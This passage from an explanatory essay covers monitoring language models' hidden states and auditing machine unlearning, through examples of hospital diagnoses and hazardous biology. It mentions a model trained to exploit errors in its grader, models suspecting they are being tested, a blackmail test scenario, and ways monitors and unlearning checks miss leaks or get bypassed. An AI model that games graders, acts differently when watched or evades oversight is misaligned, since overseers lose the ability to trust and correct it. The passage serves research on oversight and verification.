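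They also used the explanations to intervene on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", and the explanation suggested that the model had planned this word. They edited the explanation to describe a mouse, converted the original and edited explanations into vectors, and added the difference to the hidden state. The model switched its rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house".

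The method can be used to find out whether a model suspects that it is being tested, which nobody can observe directly. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the explanations showed this suspicion for more than 5% of responses, and in seven of those 10 the models never wrote that they suspected a test. Making the prompts more realistic tended to reduce the rate, as expected if the method works.

The same study contains two examples of a misleading clean result. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, the autoencoder detected suspicion less often than a reader of the plain text did. It had examined only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long, and it found no suspicion even at tokens next to a written statement of it. Another test used a model trained to exploit known errors in the system that graded it. An autoencoder at a layer just before the middle of the network revealed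 the model's knowledge of these errors, but autoencoders two-thirds of the way through did not.

Two later audits suggest that the explanations capture the subject of a text better than its details. Dingeto changed claims one at a time in explanations from a public autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, and only about 2% of 1,517 claims made a measurable difference to the reconstruction. The true share is probably higher, since the same kind of test detected a topic known to be in the hidden state only 28% of the time. Denamganaï used the reconstructor to compare true explanations with false ones. The true explanation beat explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but beat versions with one false claim only 60.2% of the time. With a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, that is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. An autoencoder might reliably show that a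 record concerns thyroid disease and still name the wrong insurer.

Better training may help. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that training the verbaliser with a model of all the hidden states that would fit an explanation, instead of a single best guess, slowed the growth of false claims while keeping the explanations useful. Dingeto instead trained the model under study to keep chosen facts easy to read. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, a fresh probe ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time after this training, compared with 82% without it.

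A probe's failure to find a fact is stronger evidence that the fact is absent when developers have trained the model to make that fact readable. But they must choose the facts in advance, and the training also makes those facts easier to read for anyone else who can see the hidden states.

### Wording a justified claim

The hospital might announce that it monitored the model's reasoning and found no sign that insurers affect its diagnoses. How much this means depends on the share of affected diagnoses the monitor catches. If it flags none of 3,000 randomly chosen cases, the hospital can be 95% confident that it would flag fewer than 1 case in 1,000. If the monitor catches 80% of affected diagnoses, fewer than about 1 diagnosis in 800 depends on the insurer. If it catches only 2%, the limit is 1 in 20, so insurers could have affected the diagnoses of as many as 150 of the 3,000 patients.

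A justified claim has to state the observer, the secret, the input domain, the decoder class and the error rate. With invented figures, the hospital's announcement could become:

The monitor, a language model with fixed instructions, read the diagnostic model's written reasoning and diagnosis, but not its hidden states, for 3,000 randomly chosen thyroid referrals from 2026. It flagged none for relying on the insurer's name. We also tested the monitor on a copy of the diagnostic model that we had trained to favour some insurers. The monitor flagged 320 of 400 cases in which changing the insurer changed the diagnosis, and none of 400 in which the diagnosis stayed the same. If the monitor is equally sensitive on ordinary referrals, we are 95% confident that the insurer's name affected fewer than about 1 in 800 diagnoses.

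Each part of the claim suggests a way to strengthen it:

| Part | In the hospital's claim | Evidence that would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | Reads the reasoning and diagnosis | Checks of hidden states at several layers and many positions |
| Secret | The insurer's name | Tests of other details that reveal the insurer, such as a clinic's address |
| Input domain | Thyroid referrals from 2026 | Other departments, later records and deliberate attempts to fool the monitor |
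| Decoder class | One language model with fixed instructions | Stronger text monitors and several kinds of freshly trained probe |
| Error rate | Misses 20% of test cases | Test cases in which the influence arose without special training, labelled by more than one judge |

The monitor's error rate is the weakest part of the evidence, because an influence that developers train into a model may be easier to detect than one that arises by accident.

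For this secret, the hospital could get better evidence without a monitor by changing the insurer in the same 3,000 records and comparing the diagnoses. That comparison works even if the model's reasoning never mentions the insurer. Monitors are more useful when nobody can set the secret directly, as with a model's suspicion that it is being tested.

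## Does unlearning remove a dependence or hide it?

The hospital could test whether an insurer's name affected a diagnosis by changing the name and running the model again. If the secret is part of the training data, the equivalent test is to retrain the model without that data, which costs too much to do often for a large model. Unlearning is a cheaper attempt to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. A company might do this because a patient has withdrawn consent, or because it wants to publish a model's weights without helping anyone make a biological weapon.

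### Exact and approximate unlearning

Let D be the full training data, F the part that the company must forget, and R the rest. Training, written A, is partly random because the initial weights and the order of the data vary, so it produces a distribution of possible models. The unlearning procedure U starts from the trained model A(D) and tries to remove F's influence. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) writes exact unlearning as an equality:

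**distribution of U(A(D), D, F) = distribution of A(R)**

Exact unlearning is a form of noninterference in which the forgotten data F is the secret, the retained data R is the public input, and the observer can see the final weights. If two companies have the same R but forget different F, exact unlearning gives both the same distribution of models, so an observer can't learn anything from the weights about what either company deleted.

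Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, use an approximate version borrowed from differential privacy. Let X be the unlearned model and Y a model from some reference procedure that uses only R. For every set S of possible models,

**Pr[X ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Y ∈ S] + δ**

and the same must hold with X and Y exchanged. S can be any test result, such as "the model completes this patient's address correctly". Suppose 1% of models trained without the patient's record would do so by luck, and δ is zero. With ε = 0.1, at most 1.1% of unlearned models may do so. With ε = 3 the limit is 20%, and with ε = 5 there is no limit for this test, because e⁵ is 148.

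Delta allows rare exceptions of any size. With δ = 0.01, the procedure could return the original model, with the patient's record intact, one time in a hundred. In exact unlearning, both numbers are zero.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues also built an audit that can refute a claimed ε:

1. Divide some of the data into batches, pick about half of them at random, and train a model on those and the retained data.
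2. Unlearn the chosen batches.
3. Guess from the unlearned model which batches it had trained on, leaving out the uncertain ones.

If unlearning works perfectly, about half of the guesses will be right. Accuracy above that gives a lower bound on ε. On a small image classifier, the bound was 81.5 for further training on the retained data, and 79.5 for a method that first trains the model to do worse on the forgotten data. Even the smaller bound gives a limit of e⁷⁹·⁵, which is too large to matter in practice. A third method comes with a proof, but its bound was 142.5. The proof assumes a convex loss, meaning one shaped like a single bowl, and neural networks don't have one.

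Two methods whose guarantees do cover neural networks passed the audit. For one of them, however, the bound stayed near zero even when the guarantee allowed an ε of 100,000, so the method may have passed either because it unlearned well or because the audit failed to detect a leak.

### Why finished weights can't prove it

The audit tests a method by running it dozens of times, but a regulator or a patient usually has only one finished model. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that the model's weights can't prove that training left out certain data.

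At each training step, the software calculates how each example in a small batch would change the weights and applies the average, so different batches can produce the same update. In a model with a single weight, two examples that would change it by 2 and 4 move it by 3, and so do two others that would change it by 1 and 5. A company that must forget the example behind the 4 could therefore leave the model unchanged, replace that batch in its records with the other one, and claim that it never used the example.

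Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They prove that suitable replacement batches can exist, up to a small error, for the standard training method, and they find such batches for standard models and datasets. An inspector who recalculates each step from the company's records has to tolerate small errors anyway, because different hardware rounds numbers differently. The same weights can therefore come from training with the data or without it, so a claim of unlearning has to be about the procedure that produced the weights.

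*The Measure of Deception* (2025) argues in response that forging is hard, proving that, under certain assumptions about the data, a randomly chosen example has almost no chance of reproducing a given training step. This agrees with earlier experiments that found forging difficult and detectable, and it makes honest-looking training records better evidence. But a dishonest company would engineer its examples rather than choose them at random, and the result doesn't help someone who has only the weights.

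*zkUnlearner* (2025) tries to verify the unlearning procedure instead. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data. It also adds defences against two published forging methods. Even a perfect proof of this kind can't show that the company deleted its old copy of the model.

Testing a model's weights can sometimes disprove the claim that unlearning removed their dependence on the forgotten data. If the model prints a random 16-character code that appeared only in that data, it almost certainly learned the code there.

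### Deleting data and deleting knowledge

After exact unlearning, a model can still be able to state every fact it could state before. Suppose a company deletes a news article about a firm's move to Leeds, but ten other pages in R mention the move. A model retrained without the article will still be able to state where the firm is. This satisfies the definition, because noninterference allows the output to depend on public inputs, and R, which is public, implies the fact.

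*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this privacy goal from the goal of removing a capability. For privacy, F is a definite list of records. Developers who want to remove a capability, such as designing pathogens, only have examples of what the model shouldn't be able to do, and the training data may teach that capability in places nobody has listed.

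Filtering out every text that contains the unwanted knowledge also removes useful material. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) wanted a model trained on Wikipedia to know no biology. Removing the biology articles left some biology in articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. When they removed those articles too, the model knew less biology but also became worse at the related subjects.

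### Guarantees from retraining, filtering and removable parts

Exact unlearning takes the least computation when the company prepares for it before training. *SoK* (2026) describes SISA, which splits the data into separate parts called shards, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions. To remove a record, the company retrains only the model whose shard contained it. With 20 shards of equal size, one request takes about a twentieth of the computation of full retraining. The saving shrinks when requests arrive together, since 20 requests spread at random would affect about 13 of the 20 shards.

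The guarantee is exact as long as nothing outside the shard, such as the rule for combining predictions, has learned from the record. But more shards mean more models to train and store, and less data for each. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes SISA as rarely practical for modern language models, and *DP2Unlearning* (2025) reaches the same conclusion because SISA requires saving, retraining and running so many models. FlexOlmo's removable experts are a similar but more practical approach, provided developers skip the step that adjusts the routing on everyone's combined data.

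Filtering removes documents before training, so the model can't depend on their contents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their strongest filter dropped 8% to 9% of documents. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterwards, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

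The guarantee covers only what the filter catches. Shilov and colleagues note that one classifier from this work found 98% of the hazardous biology, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. Developers who want to keep more harmless text have to let more hazardous text through.

Another approach confines the unwanted knowledge to parts of the network that developers can delete. Shilov and colleagues reserve a few attention heads and MLP units in each layer for this purpose. Text labeled "unwanted" can update only the reserved parts, while text without a label updates the whole network. The researchers also switch the reserved parts off for some of the ordinary text, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

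To test how well this copes with missing labels, researchers trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens had no label. With a filter, the model would have trained on all of them as usual. Instead, after the deletion, it knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% of the unlabeled amount. This leakage was smaller in larger models, although the largest tested had only 64 million parameters.

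This method doesn't give noninterference, even with perfect labels. The reserved parts are active while the model learns from unlabelled text, so they affect how that text changes the other weights. Information about the unwanted data can therefore reach those weights indirectly, much like an implicit flow.

Moving knowledge after ordinary training is harder. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves a finished model's hazardous knowledge into new experts, then removes those experts. Before a further step to clean up what remained, the model still scored 64.3% on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge where guessing gets 25%. A version that only controlled which weights the hazardous data could update left the score at 68.4%, because the original experts already held the knowledge.

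### The same outputs from different weights

Most unlearning methods fine-tune a finished model until it gives the desired outputs. Lee and colleagues tested whether that is enough, even in ideal conditions. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to copy the oracle until the two gave almost identical outputs in both languages, so the bilingual model appeared to have forgotten Korean.

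The unlearned model relearned Korean much faster than the oracle did when both were trained on Korean text for up to 500 steps. The knowledge, or at least something that made it easy to recover, was still in the weights. A second model, trained from random initial weights to copy the oracle, relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The same pattern appeared in models that had to keep addition and subtraction but forget multiplication and division.

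Distillation trains a new model to copy another's outputs. Developers don't usually have an oracle to copy, so Lee and colleagues first applied ordinary unlearning methods and then distilled the resulting models into new ones. The new models relearned more slowly than the unlearned originals, in some cases almost as slowly as models trained on filtered data. Results were worse when the original unlearning was poor. In arithmetic, a method called MaxEnt, which makes a model's predictions on unwanted text as uncertain as possible, left 80% accuracy on the wanted problems and 1.3% on the unwanted ones. RMU, which scrambles the hidden states for unwanted text, left 62% and 6.8%, and its distilled model was less resistant to relearning.

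Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

**damaged weights = (1 − α) · unlearned weights + α · β · random noise**

When α is 0, nothing changes, and when α and β are both 1, the model starts again from random weights. At its strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of a model trained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the training data. On Gemma-2-2B, which the researchers hadn't trained, it improved resistance but lowered the score on a test of general knowledge by 4.88%. They think this was because they could run only a short distillation.

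Distillation has no formal guarantee. Lee and colleagues distilled on unlabelled training data that still included the unwanted text. The new model therefore receives that text as input, although it learns to copy the unlearned model's outputs instead of predicting the text. Those outputs come from a model that had trained on F, and they include a probability for every possible token, so they could carry a lot of information about F.

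A model can also resist relearning even though its training depended on the data. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, but used some of them during pretraining for occasional steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. At a billion parameters, this model needed about 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model trained with filtering alone did.

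The model's weights still depend on the medical documents, because those documents determined the suppression steps. This is a sensible trade-off for a developer who wants to keep a capability from people who would misuse it. But if a patient had withdrawn consent, the company would have trained on the records it promised to forget.

### How much knowledge comes back

Brief retraining is the most informative of these tests, but its results depend heavily on how recovery is defined. The table shows how many tokens of text on the removed subject a model needed before it predicted such text as well as a model trained on all the data. The biology figures come from Shilov and colleagues, and the medicine figures from Glarou and Jaggi.

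| Method | Biology, 254 million parameters | Medicine, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 85 to 92 million | 0.10 million |
| RMU | 13 million | 0.15 million, with filtering |
| Removable heads and units | 92 million | Not tested |
| Suppression during pretraining | Not tested | 2.09 million |

Filtering looks very strong in one column and very weak in the other, probably in large part because the two studies measured relearning against different targets. Shilov and colleagues compared their models with one that had trained on the same kind of Wikipedia articles as the test. Glarou and Jaggi trained on web pages but tested on medical papers from PubMed, so even the unfiltered model had seen little text in that style and was easy to match. A company that reports only that its model "resists relearning" leaves out the target, which is the most important part of the result.

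Some of the recovery is also new learning. The fair comparison is with a model that never saw the data and receives the same retraining. In a hypothetical example, unlearning cuts a model's score from 80% to 30%, and brief retraining raises it to 70%. If the comparison model reaches only 35%, most of the recovery came from knowledge still in the weights. If it reaches 68%, nearly all of the recovery was new learning.

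Roland and colleagues made this kind of comparison with a fixed retraining budget of about half a million tokens per subject. Retraining reversed most of the effect of MaxEnt, while models with deleted modules resisted retraining about as well as filtered ones. The researchers expect that a much larger budget would partly restore even a filtered model's knowledge.

A higher score may not mean that knowledge has returned. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on the biology part of WMDP. They therefore excluded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model scores each answer without seeing the others. When they altered the filtered models' hidden states to bring out hidden knowledge, the models improved on the multiple-choice version but not on the other. They suspect the models had learned tricks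 for multiple-choice tests.

Probe results need the same comparison with a model that never saw the data, because that model's hidden states may also encode whatever R implies. If a probe fails to find the facts, that is only weak evidence that they are gone.

Changing the numerical precision tests whether unlearning depends on very small changes to the weights. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.43 to 0.41, and the company then rounds its weights to one decimal place to save memory. Both values become 0.4, so rounding undoes the change. An auditor can measure the effect by scoring the model on the forgotten material before and after rounding, and doing the same with a model that never saw that material.

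Tests that look only at outputs miss most of this. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the bilingual model and the oracle gave nearly the same outputs, and only retraining exposed the difference, so a good score doesn't show what a model would do after further training. An input cue can also reverse unlearning that appeared successful, most reliably when the cue sits at an attention-sink position. Test prompts without the cue would not reveal the problem, and an auditor who doesn't know the cue has little chance of finding it. Even without a deliberate cue, a few hundred prompts can miss every leak, as in Feng and Stiller's audits.

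### When hiding is enough

Defenders of suppression can argue that many companies don't need to remove knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes three levels of unlearning: the model stops producing the unwanted material, its internal representation of the material weakens, or the knowledge is gone. According to the survey, the first level is adequate under normal conditions against people who can only send prompts, though unusual prompts may still draw out the material. Only the third level would protect a model from someone who has its weights, and the survey describes reaching it as an unsolved problem for large language models.

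This is a reasonable reply for a company that keeps its weights private and can watch for suspicious prompts, but it is weaker if customers can fine-tune the model. O'Brien and colleagues tested a suppression method called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's hidden states when it processes harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly made it ineffective, so a customer could remove the protection by accident. The fine-tuning didn't change the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology.

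Suppression can also keep a model from using dangerous information supplied in its prompt, which removal can't do. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer to a question about dangerous biology, the models used it and answered well. Models with circuit breaking mostly didn't. A model that can search the web may therefore need suppression as well as filtering. However, no combination of defenses they tested withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

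The right test depends on what the company claims:

- **"We no longer use this patient's record."** The evidence has to come from the training procedure, such as a verified record of retraining without the patient's data, or a method with a proven ε and δ together with proof that the company ran it. Repeated runs of the method can refute the claimed ε. Refusing to discuss the patient is irrelevant, because a suppressed model may do the same.
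- **"Users of our service can't get this information."** Testers should search for prompts that extract it, on the version that customers use, with the same numerical precision. One success refutes the claim. If the company allows fine-tuning, testers should repeat the search after harmless fine-tuning.
- **"Our published model lacks this capability."** Testers should retrain it with a stated amount of data and compare it with a model that never saw the material. They should also supply relevant documents in the prompt, since a model that has forgotten a subject may still be able to use a textbook.
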